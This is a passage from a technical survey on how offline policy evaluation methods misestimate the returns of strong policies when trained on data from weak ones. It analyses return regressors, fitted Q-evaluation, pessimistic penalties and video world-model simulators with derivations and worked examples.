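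One of these experiments is close to return prediction. The network received an image and predicted the reward for each label, which was 1 point if correct and −4 if wrong, with 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, each label is right for a tenth of the images, so its average reward is −3.5. When Kang and colleagues added noise to pictures of cars, the predicted rewards moved towards these averages. This shift makes the prediction far too low for the correct label, which is still worth 1 point, and slightly too high for a wrong label, which is worth −4.

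The arithmetic is the same for policies. If $m$ is the average training return and the prediction has moved a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the true return to $m$, then

$$\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi) = -\lambda\,\big(J(\pi) - m\big).$$

The error is negative for every policy better than the training average, and its size grows with the strength of the policy. If the lander policies used for training have returns spread evenly between −200 and 50, then $m = -75$, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the regression would predict 87.5 for a policy whose true return is 250. Training sets full of very bad policies make this worse because they lower $m$. Faccio and colleagues had too many bad policies in their data for simulated walking and hopping tasks, where a bad policy falls over and its episode ends after a few steps, so failed attempts quickly fill the stored data.

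Kang and colleagues also examined why the drift happens. Each layer of a network multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, the bias. After training, the weights respond strongly only to the few directions in which the training features lie. An unfamiliar input produces features that lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication returns a smaller signal. The signal shrinks again at the next layer, and by the end the output depends mostly on the biases. The measurements agreed with each step of this account. As the researchers distorted the inputs more, the features in the later layers shrank, and a smaller share of them lay in the directions that the weights respond to. When the researchers calculated the network's output with no signal in one of its last layers, the result was close to the optimal constant. They also proved a version of the shrinking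 for deep ReLU networks, but only for two-class classification.

This may not carry over to policies. Kang and colleagues limit their claim to inputs with many dimensions. Policy networks meet this condition (the lander policies in Zhang and colleagues' experiment have about 1,400 weights), but Kang and colleagues also assume that the labels are distributed similarly in the training and test data. A performance split violates that assumption because every test return is higher than every training return.

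The errors of Zhang and colleagues rule out a complete drift, at least if the returns are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After training on the lowest share $q$ of policies, a regressor that always predicted the training average, $q/2$, would have a signed bias of −0.5 at any training share. Its mean squared error would be

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{(1-q)^2}{12},$$

or about 0.30 at a share of 20%. The largest error that they report at that share is 0.19. A partial drift is possible: with $\lambda \approx 0.77$, the formula for the drift reproduces the end-to-end error of 0.1783 on the pendulum. At an 80% share, complete drift would give an error of 0.25, more than ten times any of the reported errors.

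Xu and colleagues proved that a network's predictions continue along a line when an input is stretched in one direction. Kang and colleagues found that predictions settle toward a constant when noise, blur or new drawing styles change what sort of input it is. A stronger policy might differ from the training policies in both ways. It might brake a little earlier than the best of them, which continues an existing trend, and also fire a last burn above the pad, which none of them did. The network would then extend its line for the first change and respond weakly to the second. This is a guess about how the two findings combine, since neither study used policy weights as inputs.

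### Features learned from weak policies

The regressor can only distinguish between policies if its encoder does. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the representations of two strong policies, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of the network $\mathbb{V}$ that turns a representation into a predicted return. Then

$$|\mathbb{V}(x_1) - \mathbb{V}(x_2)| \le L\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert,$$

so policies with nearly the same representation receive nearly the same prediction. An encoder that trains on weak policies has no incentive to separate strong ones. Among landers that always crash, the return may depend mostly on whether the craft spins or falls straight. Among landers that reach the pad, it depends more on fuel and the timing of the last burn. A feature that records spin is useful for the first group and nearly constant in the second.

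Poor separation makes predictions similar, but it doesn't by itself make them low. They are low if the encoder places strong policies next to the best weak ones, because the returns the regressor has learned for that region are near the top of the training range, below what the strong policies achieve. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' maps, in which better policies were hard to tell apart after training on the weakest fifth.

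The weights of their random encoder never change, so training on weak policies cannot have removed any distinctions from it. If losing distinctions were the main cause of the errors, the random encoder should have clearly lower error than the trained ones. On the pendulum at a 20% share, its error was within the range of theirs. Large errors can therefore occur even when the encoder has lost nothing in training, though a random encoder may separate strong policies poorly for other reasons.

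Training on weak policies seems to have harmed some encoders. The action-based and transition-based encoders had higher errors than the random one on both tasks. On the lander, the action-based encoder's error was almost twice as high, but the difference for the transition-based encoder was within the variation between trials. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the random encoder separated policies fairly well on the lander without any training. They suggest this could be due to either the task or the encoder's structure, which processes each layer of the policy network separately.

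In the pole-balancing experiment of Harb and colleagues, the regressor received either a policy's raw weights or a fingerprint of its responses to artificial states. The choice made little difference for linear policies. For policies with a hidden layer, the search failed with raw weights but came close to the maximum return with a fingerprint of 20 artificial states. Training returns were capped at 30 in both cases, so weak policies contained enough information to guide the search, but the regressor could use it only with the fingerprint.

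The results with digit classifiers suggest that an encoder learns something from weak policies, but less than it would from better ones. Faccio and colleagues also used fingerprints, and the artificial inputs that their regressor learned can be viewed as images. Some of these images came to resemble digits even when the regressor trained only on random classifiers, but the resemblance was clearer when the researchers kept adding improved classifiers to the training data. With the improved classifiers, the final classifier reached 82.5% accuracy with 10 artificial inputs and 87% with 50, compared with about 65% when the regressor trained only on random ones. Better features may not explain the whole gap, because the regressor trained on improved classifiers also had better examples from which to predict returns.

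### Sorting by return flattens the slope

The last mechanism would affect even a simple linear regression. Suppose landers with a gentle descent usually earn higher returns, but some do badly for other reasons, such as drifting away from the pad. An analyst who keeps only policies with low returns will discard most of the gentle landers and keep the ones that drifted. In the remaining data, a gentle descent appears to be worth less than it is. Statisticians call this kind of selection truncation on the dependent variable.

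We can derive the size of the effect if we assume that the return $Y$ and a single score $X$, which summarises the policy's features, are jointly normal. Their covariance is $C$, their variances are $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, and $\rho^2$ is the share of the variance in returns that the score explains. Over all policies, the regression of $Y$ on $X$ has slope $\beta = C/\sigma_X^2$.

We first describe the score in terms of the return:

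$$X = a + \frac{C}{\sigma_Y^2}\,Y + e,$$

where $a$ is a constant and $e$ is independent of $Y$, with variance $\sigma_X^2(1-\rho^2)$. Selecting policies by their returns changes the distribution of $Y$ but not that of $e$. If the selection leaves a share $\theta$ of the variance of $Y$, the covariance between $X$ and $Y$ shrinks to $\theta C$. The variance of $X$ becomes

$$\rho^2\theta\sigma_X^2 + (1-\rho^2)\sigma_X^2 = \sigma_X^2\big(1-\rho^2(1-\theta)\big).$$

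Dividing the new covariance by the new variance gives the slope $\beta_{\text{sel}}$ among the selected policies, and

$$\frac{\beta_{\text{sel}}}{\beta} = \frac{\theta}{1-\rho^2(1-\theta)}.$$

If the features explain the return completely, so that $\rho^2 = 1$, the ratio is 1 and sorting does no harm. Otherwise the slope is too small. The middle columns of this table use a $\theta$ of about 0.22, which is the value for the lowest 20% of a normal distribution. The third column gives the prediction for a policy whose features imply a return one standard deviation above the average of all policies, so an accurate regression would predict 1.

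| Share explained, $\rho^2$ | Slope ratio, normal returns | Prediction where 1 is accurate | Slope ratio, evenly spread returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.79 | 0.08 |

With $\rho^2 = 0.5$, the regression predicts a return well below average for a policy well above average. With several jointly normal features instead of one score, selection shrinks all their slopes by the same factor. The predicted returns are then too low and too close together, but they rank the policies in the same order as a regression on the full range would.

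The last column applies to evenly spread returns, such as those in the data of Zhang and colleagues. The derivation still holds for them because it requires only that $e$ have the same variance at every level of return, not that returns be normal. The variance within the lowest fifth of an evenly spread range is only 4% of the variance of the whole range, so $\theta = 0.04$ and the flattening is much stronger than for normal returns.

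Their random-split errors give a rough value for $\rho^2$. If returns run from 0 to 1, their variance is about 0.083. The end-to-end error on the pendulum is 0.0048, so the features explain about 94% of that variance, and the slope should fall to 0.42 of its full size. On the lander, the error is 0.0017, which implies 98% and a slope ratio of 0.67. The average prediction for a policy with true return $y$ would be $0.1 + k(y - 0.1)$, where $k$ is $\rho^2$ times the slope ratio. For a regression on the full range, $k$ would be $\rho^2$, which is slightly below 1 only because we have grouped the policies by true return.

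This gives the following squared errors at a 20% share:

| Task | $k$ | Error from selection alone | Reported end-to-end error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.178 |
| Lander | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.066 |

On these assumptions, selection alone would produce more than half of the squared error on each task, and it would also explain why the error is larger on the pendulum. But the calculation implies that a regressor with the random encoder should have a training error of at least 0.002 on the weak pendulum policies, because its features leave that much unexplained. Zhang and colleagues reported a training error of only about 0.0002. The features may describe weak policies better than policies in general, in which case the flattening is weaker than calculated. Or the network may have memorised individual training policies, in which case a formula for linear regression is a poor guide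 to its predictions for other policies.

Noise in the measured returns also lowers $\rho^2$. That noise was small in this experiment, but a team that measures each policy over five or ten episodes will pick some of its "weak" policies because they had unlucky episodes. Better features cannot predict the part of the return that is due to chance.

### When predictions are too high instead

None of these mechanisms guarantees underestimation. Linear extrapolation overestimates returns when they level off. In the survival example, a regressor trained on policies that fail once in 100 or once in 1,000 steps learns that return rises by 532 points for each tenfold reduction in failures. It predicts a return of 1,164 for a policy that fails once in 10,000 steps, which is above both the true value of 952 and the task's maximum of 1,000. Many tasks have a maximum return, so a regressor trained on policies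 of middling strength may overestimate stronger policies, while one trained on the weakest policies underestimates them.

Drift and flattening both cause overestimates for policies worse than the training data, because they pull predictions up towards the training average. The slope ratio is the same for the top fifth of a normal distribution as for the bottom fifth. With $\rho^2 = 0.9$, a regressor trained on the strongest fifth would predict −0.27 for a policy whose features imply −1. These overestimates matter wherever the data come mostly from successful policies or skilled people.

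Networks also don't always drift towards the average. Kang and colleagues trained a model to estimate people's ages from photographs and found that one kind of noise, scattered extreme pixels, moved its predictions further from the constant. The model predicted higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A regressor for lander policies might similarly learn that more engine thrust goes with higher returns, since the weakest policies barely fire their engines, and then overrate a policy that fires its engines all the time.

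Policies found by searching for a high predicted return need particular caution. Kang and colleagues found that images altered to mislead a digit classifier also produced larger features inside the network and predictions further from the constant than ordinary images did. A search that follows a regressor's gradient alters a policy in much the same way, and it will favour policies whose returns the regressor overestimates. Zhang and colleagues observed underestimation for policies from ordinary training runs, which no one had selected for their predicted returns.

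When the policies don't come from a performance split, unseen states can also contain penalties. A warehouse robot that moves faster than earlier ones may have collisions that they never had. A regressor trained on the slower robots has no data on how much those collisions lower the return, so its prediction for the faster robot may well be too high.

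## Fitted Q-evaluation when the data rarely show success

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) has to generalise across states and actions rather than across whole policies. If weak policies produced the data, few transitions come from the later stages of successful episodes. Errors in the values of those late states propagate back, step by step, to the starting state, whose value is the estimate, and can easily make a strong policy look worse than it is. But FQE can also overestimate, and most research on related algorithms has been about overestimation.

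### The algorithm step by step

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced FQE to check whether a policy learned from old data would respect set limits, such as keeping a simulated racing car in its lane. They wrote it for costs, but the steps are the same for rewards. FQE starts from an arbitrary Q-function $Q_0$ and repeats the first four steps for $K$ rounds:

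1. Take every logged transition $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)$, where $s'_i$ is the next state.
2. Query the target policy for the action $\pi(s'_i)$ that it would choose in the next state.
3. Compute a one-step target from the logged reward and the previous round's Q-function, $y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}(s'_i, \pi(s'_i))$. If the episode ended there, the target is just $r_i$.
4. Fit a new Q-function by regression on these targets: $Q_k = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(f(s_i,a_i) - y_i\big)^2$.
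5. After the last round, average $Q_K(s_0, \pi(s_0))$ over the starting states. This average is the estimate $\hat{J}(\pi)$.

If the target policy is random, steps 2 and 5 average over its possible actions.

Because $Q_{k-1}$ stays fixed while the analyst fits $Q_k$, each round is an ordinary regression. The best prediction for a state-action pair is the mean of its targets, so chance variation in the next state averages out. *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* (2021) derives FQE this way. Neural network versions usually don't fit every round to completion. They compute the targets with a separate copy of the network and update that copy at intervals, as *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) describes.

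If fitted Q-evaluation starts with $Q_0$ at zero everywhere, $Q_1$ includes only the next reward, $Q_2$ the next two, and so on. With a separate value for every state, a landing bonus at step 200 would take about 200 rounds to affect the estimate at the start. An analyst who starts from zero and stops too early will therefore underestimate any policy that earns most of its reward late.

### Actions and states missing from the log

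The next state $s'_i$ in step 3 always comes from the log, but the pair $(s'_i, \pi(s'_i))$ may not appear there. For the lander that always cut its engine near the ground, every logged visit to the state just above the pad has the engine off and ends in a crash. If the target policy would fire the engine in that state, FQE uses the value of firing to compute the regression target. No logged example constrains that value, so it depends entirely on how the network generalises.

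The log also lacks the states that would follow the burn, in which the craft slows down, touches the pad and comes to rest. FQE evaluates the Q-function only in logged states, so the value it assigns to firing must account for everything that would happen afterwards, including the 100 points for landing. If the network gives firing about the same value as the logged action, the estimate omits the bonus. This could happen because, as Kang and colleagues found, predictions drift towards an average on unfamiliar inputs.

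### How one-step errors add up

We can trace exactly how errors reach the estimate. Let $\varepsilon_k(s,a)$ be the one-step error in round $k$, the difference between the fitted value and the target's true mean:

$$\varepsilon_k(s,a) = Q_k(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}(s',\pi(s'))\big].$$

The true Q-function satisfies the same equation with no error, $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',\pi(s'))]$. Subtracting one from the other gives a recursion for the total error $e_k = Q_k - Q^\pi$:

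$$e_k(s,a) = \varepsilon_k(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[e_{k-1}(s',\pi(s'))\big].$$

Applying it repeatedly from the starting states, we get

$$\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\varepsilon_{K-t}(s_t,a_t)\big] + \gamma^K\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e_0(s_K,a_K)\big].$$

The expectations are over the path the target policy would follow in the real environment, so the error of the estimate is the discounted sum of the one-step errors along that path, plus a remainder from $Q_0$ that shrinks with more rounds. One-step errors of opposite sign cancel, but if the errors are mostly negative in the states a strong policy visits, they add up to an underestimate, even if the average error over the logged data is zero.

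A bound follows if we limit how far the policy's path can depart from the log. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of logged state-action pairs. Suppose that at every step, the target policy produces any given pair at most $C$ times as often as the log does, and that the root-mean-square one-step error over $\mu$ is at most $\bar\varepsilon$ in every round. The average size of the one-step error at any step of the path is then at most $\sqrt{C}\,\bar\varepsilon$, and

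$$\big|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{C}\;\bar\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^K \max_{s,a}|e_0(s,a)|.$$

$C$ is the coverage term, a version of the concentrability coefficient, and it is infinite if the target policy uses a state-action pair that the log never contains. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon term $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100, so with $C = 25$ a typical one-step error of 0.1 points could become an error of 50 points in the estimate. If the one-step error is proportional to the largest possible value, which also grows as $1/(1-\gamma)$, the bound grows with the square of the horizon. *Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports this rate for methods that keep a learned policy close to its data.

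The bound describes a worst case and doesn't give the sign of the error. For $\bar\varepsilon$ to stay small, the model must be able to fit the targets of every round, not just represent the final answer $Q^\pi$. *A Tutorial* (2025), on the theory of learning from logged data, explains that such learning needs assumptions about the model as well as about coverage, and that assumptions sufficient for ordinary supervised learning may not be enough.

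### Error amplification in practice

Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, studied what happens when the model can represent the answer but not all the intermediate targets. They used a linear version of FQE, in which the Q-function is a weighted sum of fixed features, $Q(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a)$. If weights $\theta^*$ give the true values, the error in the weights follows

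$$\theta_k - \theta^* = \gamma L\,(\theta_{k-1} - \theta^*) + \text{terms from noise and regularisation}.$$

The matrix $L$ depends on how the features of the logged state-action pairs relate to the features of the next states combined with the target policy's actions. If $\gamma L$ amplifies errors in some direction, those errors grow geometrically with each round.

Suppose a log contains a single transition whose only feature is 1, and the next state-action pair has the feature 1.5. With $\theta^* = 100$, the true values are 100 and 150, so the reward must be $100 - 0.99 \times 150 = -48.5$. Each round multiplies the error by $0.99 \times 1.5 = 1.485$. Starting from $\theta_0 = 0$, the error grows from −100 to about −5,200 after ten rounds. Starting from $\theta_0 = 200$, it reaches about +5,200. The estimate diverges even though the data contain no noise and the model can represent the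 true values, and the starting guess determines the direction.

Wang and colleagues proved that this does not happen if either the features can represent every target that could arise or the log is already very close to what the target policy would produce. The second condition requires the mean square of the next-step features to be less than $1/\gamma^2$ times that of the logged features in every direction. For $\gamma = 0.99$, this allows an excess of only 2%. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that whole trajectories are enough for efficient evaluation when a linear model can represent the true values and coverage is adequate. FQE doesn't benefit from this result directly, because it treats the log as separate transitions.

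To test the problem in practice, Wang and colleagues trained a strong policy on each of six simulated control tasks. They used the last hidden layer of the value network from that training as the features. Each log started with a million transitions from the strong policy. They then added either as many as two million transitions from random policies or a million from one of four weaker policies, and used FQE to evaluate the strong policy.

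More data from other policies generally made the estimates worse. With logs that included one of the weaker policies, the root-mean-square error exceeded 1,000 in 9 of the 24 combinations of task and weaker policy. True values averaged about 337 on one of the tasks, a simulated walking robot called *Walker2d*. The error was smaller than the difference in value between the strong and weaker policies in only 5 of the 24 combinations, and the other 19 estimates were too inaccurate to establish which policy was better.

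A second method, which solves for the weights directly instead of iterating, was also sensitive to the added data. Its error on *Walker2d* rose from about 14 with only the strong policy's data to 68 with two million random transitions added.

These conditions favoured FQE. At least 30% of every log came from the target policy, and Wang and colleagues chose the regularisation strength that gave the lowest true error, which an analyst could not do in practice. The results still don't establish underestimation, because root-mean-square error doesn't show whether estimates were too high or too low. Mixing in data from a weaker policy also didn't always produce a larger error. On *CartPole*, the pole-balancing task, the error was above 1,000 with the second-best of the weaker policies but only about 15 with the worst. The experiment used frozen features, so a network that adapts its features during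 FQE might behave differently.

### A chain of five stages

An example shows how rare success can produce underestimation specifically. An episode has five stages and ends if the agent fails one. Finishing all five earns a reward of 1, with no discounting, so a policy's value is its chance of finishing. Each stage has a good action that passes 95% of the time and a bad one that passes 5%. The weak policy picks between them at random, so it passes each stage half the time. The strong policy always picks the good one and finishes with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$.

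In 1,000 episodes of the weak policy, about 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and 62 enter the successive stages. Now suppose that the model pulls its estimate of the strong policy's pass rate towards 0.5, with weight $100/(n+100)$, where $n$ is the number of entries to that stage:

$$\hat{p}_n = \frac{n \times 0.95 + 100 \times 0.5}{n + 100}.$$

This is equivalent to adding 100 imaginary attempts, half of which pass. The rule is an assumption and not part of FQE, but regularisation, or features that blur the difference between the two actions, could have a similar effect.

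Starting from $Q_0 = 0$, the first round of FQE learns the value of the last stage, the second round multiplies it by the pass rate of stage 4, and after five rounds the estimate reaches the start:

| Stage | Logged entries | Estimated pass rate | Estimated chance of finishing from here | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 125 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 250 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
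| 2 | 500 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.77 |

The estimate is 0.33 instead of 0.77. By the formula for the sum of one-step errors, about half of the 0.44 shortfall comes from the last stage, which has the fewest entries, and less than 0.02 comes from the first. The weak policy's own estimate stays correct at 0.03, because its pass rate is already 0.5. The same log can therefore give a correct estimate for the old policy and still give a poor one for the new policy.

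The underestimate comes from the way the model fills in for scarce data, not from scarcity alone. An analyst who kept a separate count for each action would see the good action about 31 times at stage 5, and the product of the five observed pass rates would be close to 0.77 on average, with a standard error of about 0.04. Because the bias comes from the model, more data from the same weak policy helps only slowly. Under the same rule, 10,000 episodes would raise the estimate to 0.68.

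### Estimates for robot policies

RoboFQE, which Deng and colleagues built for robot arms, gives some idea of how FQE performs on a similar chain of real subtasks. The reward is 1 if the robot has completed the task by the end of an episode and 0 otherwise, so the Q-function estimates a discounted chance of success. Robot logs often lack success labels, so a vision-language model supplies the missing ones by checking whether the final image matches the written instruction. During the regression, RoboFQE also fine-tunes DINOv3, a pretrained network that turns camera images into features.

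The main tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks. For each task, the log contained 50 human demonstrations and 25 attempts by partly trained policies. The target policies were trained to imitate the benchmark's demonstrations. The table lists the absolute error as a percentage of the true discounted return. The last two columns show the error after Deng and colleagues either replaced DINOv3 with an image network trained from scratch or removed the 25 attempts by partly trained policies.

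| Task group | True return | RoboFQE | Without pretrained encoder | Demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.237 | 3.4% | 9.4% | 19.2% |
| Object | 0.166 | 4.6% | 13.9% | 29.1% |
| Goal | 0.246 | 2.3% | 5.8% | 23.1% |
| Long | 0.029 | 5.6% | 32.1% | 30.9% |

The pretrained encoder made the largest difference on the long tasks, where an episode can last 520 steps. An encoder trained from scratch must learn visual features from the log alone, though adding other logs can partly compensate. When Deng and colleagues added the data from the other three groups, this encoder's error on the long tasks fell from 32% to 15%. Pooling the data lowered the error of the pretrained encoder, DINOv3, by at most one percentage point on three groups and raised it from 2.3% to 4.2% on the fourth, where the scene stays the same and only the instruction changes.

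FQE's errors of 2.3% to 5.6% on LIBERO are low, but they don't show whether it can evaluate a strong policy from weak data, because two thirds of the trajectories are human demonstrations and the log therefore contains many successes. The accuracy also varies with the policy. For a second set of policies that used joint positions as well as images, the errors ranged from 6.4% to 21.9%. On a real arm that stacked blocks, the error averaged 7.5% across three tasks, using a log of 150 demonstrations and 100 attempts by a policy that was not being evaluated.

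CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, is closer to the five-stage example. A robot must complete five subtasks in a row, and its score is the average number completed before the first failure. The log contains both successes and failures. RoboFQE estimated an average of 3.61 for a strong policy whose true average was 4.32, an underestimate of 16%. Learned simulators underestimated by much more on the same sequences. The last two columns below, which are not from Deng and colleagues, divide each completion rate by the one before it to give the pass rate for that subtask alone.

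| Subtask | True rate of getting this far | Estimated rate | True pass rate | Estimated pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The gap in completion rates widens from 0.01 to 0.22. Deng and colleagues explain that a robot reaches the later subtasks only after completing all the earlier ones, so the log contains fewer examples of how the later ones begin. The pass rates only partly fit this explanation. If scarcity alone determined the error and grew along the chain, the shortfall would be largest at the fifth subtask, as in the five-stage example. Instead, it is largest at the third, at about 0.11, and falls to about 0.04 at the fifth. The overall gap widens mainly because the shortfalls at successive subtasks compound.

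Unfamiliar images could also have lowered the estimates from the second subtask onwards, because the log comes from three simulated rooms and the test took place in a fourth. The result rests on one policy and 20 task chains, which is too little data to separate the possible causes. It is still useful evidence, because Deng and colleagues report both the estimate and the true value for a strong policy, and the sign of the error is clear.

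Fitted Q-evaluation overestimated policies when the log contained too little failure. After training on demonstrations alone, RoboFQE's errors rose to between 19% and 31%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to an upward bias, because every target before the end of an episode uses the value of a state from which a person went on to succeed. The five-stage example also produces an overestimate if the strong policy generates the log, the weak policy is evaluated, and the rule pulls pass rates towards 0.95. The weak policy's estimated chance of finishing is then 0.048, compared with a true value of 0.031.

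Deng and colleagues also evaluated a random policy that never succeeds, so its true return is zero. RoboFQE gave it positive estimates on every task. The estimates ranged from about 0.18 to 0.25 on the Spatial tasks and from about 0.36 to 0.55 on the Object and Goal tasks, within or above the range for trained policies. Adding this policy to the Spatial comparison lowered the correlation between estimated and true returns from 0.93 to 0.54.

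Some of these estimates may have been so high because the network fell back on the average value over all logged steps when it met unfamiliar actions. Many logged states come shortly before a success, where discounting has little effect, so that average can be well above the value at the start of an episode, and the network would then overestimate there. This is a guess, but it shows that drift towards an average need not lower FQE's estimates, even for good policies.

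### Policies chosen for their high estimates

FQE is closely related to fitted Q-iteration, an older algorithm that learns a policy instead of evaluating one. FQE's one-step target uses the value of the target policy's action, while fitted Q-iteration's uses the highest value of any action, $\max_a Q_{k-1}(s',a)$. The maximum tends to select actions whose estimated values are too high by chance. For example, if ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how this error enters the next round's targets and grows, especially when the log has few or no examples of some actions.

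*Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that FQE is not prone to overestimation because it takes no maximum and keeps the policy fixed. This is true of overestimation caused by the maximum, but FQE can still overestimate because of how it generalises, as the random robot policy shows.

It can also overestimate if someone has already chosen the policy for its high estimate. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, examined algorithms that alternate between estimating a policy's Q-function and changing the policy to raise the estimate, always with the same log. They treat the one-step errors as extra rewards that exist only in the estimator. If these errors $\varepsilon$ depend on the log and are the same for every policy, the estimate splits into two parts:

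$$\hat{Q}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

A policy can raise its estimated value by performing better or by visiting regions where the estimator's errors are positive. The errors are usually largest far from the logged data, so repeated optimisation tends to move the policy away from the data. The gains from these errors may eventually exceed the gains from better performance.

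The experiment used a simulated running robot and data from a policy of medium quality. At intervals during training, the researchers ran each saved policy from 1,000 stored state-action pairs and compared the returns with the estimates. The Q-function that had guided the training overestimated the returns. They also trained new Q-functions on separate data from the same behaviour policy, and these did not show the same upward bias. The new Q-functions' squared errors still tended to grow as the policy moved away from the data, which suggests that this distance made the estimates less accurate and that optimisation caused the overestimation.

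This contrast helps predict the sign of the error. If engineers train a new controller in a simulator and then evaluate it on old logs, they haven't selected it for the FQE model's errors, so nothing offsets a tendency to undervalue rare success. If they train it on those same logs, or keep the best of a hundred candidates by estimated value, selection pushes the estimate up. Both effects can occur together, so a roughly correct estimate might result from two large errors that cancel. Using a separate log for evaluation can remove much of the effect of selection, but it won't remove the underestimation if that log contains as few successes as the first.

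### Deliberate pessimism

Brandfonbrener and colleagues list several learning methods that are pessimistic about unfamiliar actions on purpose, including conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the regression that lowers the values of actions the new policy favours and raises those of actions in the log. In its simplest form, with a separate value for each state-action pair and plenty of data, each round gives

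$$Q_k(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\,Q_{k-1}(s',\pi(s'))\big] - \alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)} - 1\Big),$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is a one-step error that the designer has chosen. Averaged over the new policy's actions, it is negative whenever the two policies differ and zero when they are the same.

In the five-stage example, the strong policy chooses the good action twice as often as the weak policy does, so the penalty is $\alpha$ at every stage. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the strong policy's estimated chance of finishing falls from 0.77 to 0.55, while the weak policy's estimate does not change. The comparison is therefore biased towards the weak policy, as it was under the shrinkage rule. Unlike the shrinkage, this penalty does not get smaller as the log grows unless the designer reduces $\alpha$.

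Pessimism helps during learning because it discourages an agent from pursuing false rewards. An agent can also learn a good policy from values that are too low, as long as the right actions still have the highest values. But an analyst deciding whether a finished policy reaches a required return needs an accurate estimate of the policy's return, and the pessimism penalty is known to make such estimates too low.

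A penalty can still improve the ranking of policies. In *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021), adding a penalty on overestimation to FQE raised the average correlation between estimated and true returns from 0.01 to 0.37 over 32 tasks. The 20 policies for each task were all trained on logged data with the same algorithm under different settings, so overestimation was a likely problem. A correlation doesn't change if every estimate is too low by the same amount, so the result doesn't show how far the penalised values were from the true returns.

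Pessimism also doesn't make the regression reliable. According to *Effective Offline RL Needs Going Beyond Pessimism*, conservative methods are still unstable, and much of the improvement in modern methods comes from regularising the network's features. This fits the RoboFQE results, where a better image encoder reduced the error on every group of tasks without penalising the estimated values.

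## Learned simulators and the evaluation of strong policies

In a learned simulator, unlike in FQE, the policy acts on generated observations, so an early error can change everything that follows. Most recent work in robotics uses simulators that generate video. Several of these greatly underestimate how often capable policies succeed. Some also overestimate how often weak policies succeed, especially if the simulator's training data contain few failures.

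### Running a policy inside a video model

The analyst trains a video model on logged data to predict the next camera images from earlier images and the robot's actions. To evaluate a policy, the analyst gives it a real starting image. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the next image, and the policy chooses its next action from that image. Roboticists call this a closed-loop rollout. In an open-loop rollout, the model receives a fixed sequence of recorded actions instead. After $H$ steps, a judge scores the video as a success or a failure, and the estimate is the share of closed-loop rollouts scored as successes.

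Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, built a system of this kind, now known as WorldGym. They argue that one model could in principle evaluate any policy on any task, because all robots obey the same physical laws. A simulator does have this advantage over FQE, because the effect of firing an engine doesn't depend on what the policy will do later. Even logs of crashed landers therefore contain evidence about that effect.

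The judge can also introduce errors. Quevedo and colleagues used GPT-4o, a vision-language model, as the judge and tested it on videos with known outcomes. It recognised about 95% of successes in LIBERO but only 81% in recordings of a real robot, and it rarely accepted a failure as a success. A judge that misses 19% of successes and accepts no failures would underestimate stronger policies by a larger amount, lowering a true success rate of 0.9 to 0.73 but a rate of 0.1 only to 0.08.

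### From one wrong image to a failed episode

Suppose that at each step the simulator has a probability $\delta$ of making an error that separates the rollout from the real episode. The share of rollouts that stay accurate to the end is then

$$f = (1-\delta)^H.$$

With $\delta = 0.001$, this share is 0.80 over 220 steps, the limit for LIBERO's shortest tasks, and 0.59 over 520 steps, the limit for its longest. If accurate rollouts succeed at the policy's true rate $J$ and the rest succeed at some other rate $d$, the error of the estimate is

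$$\hat{J} - J = (1-f)(d - J).$$

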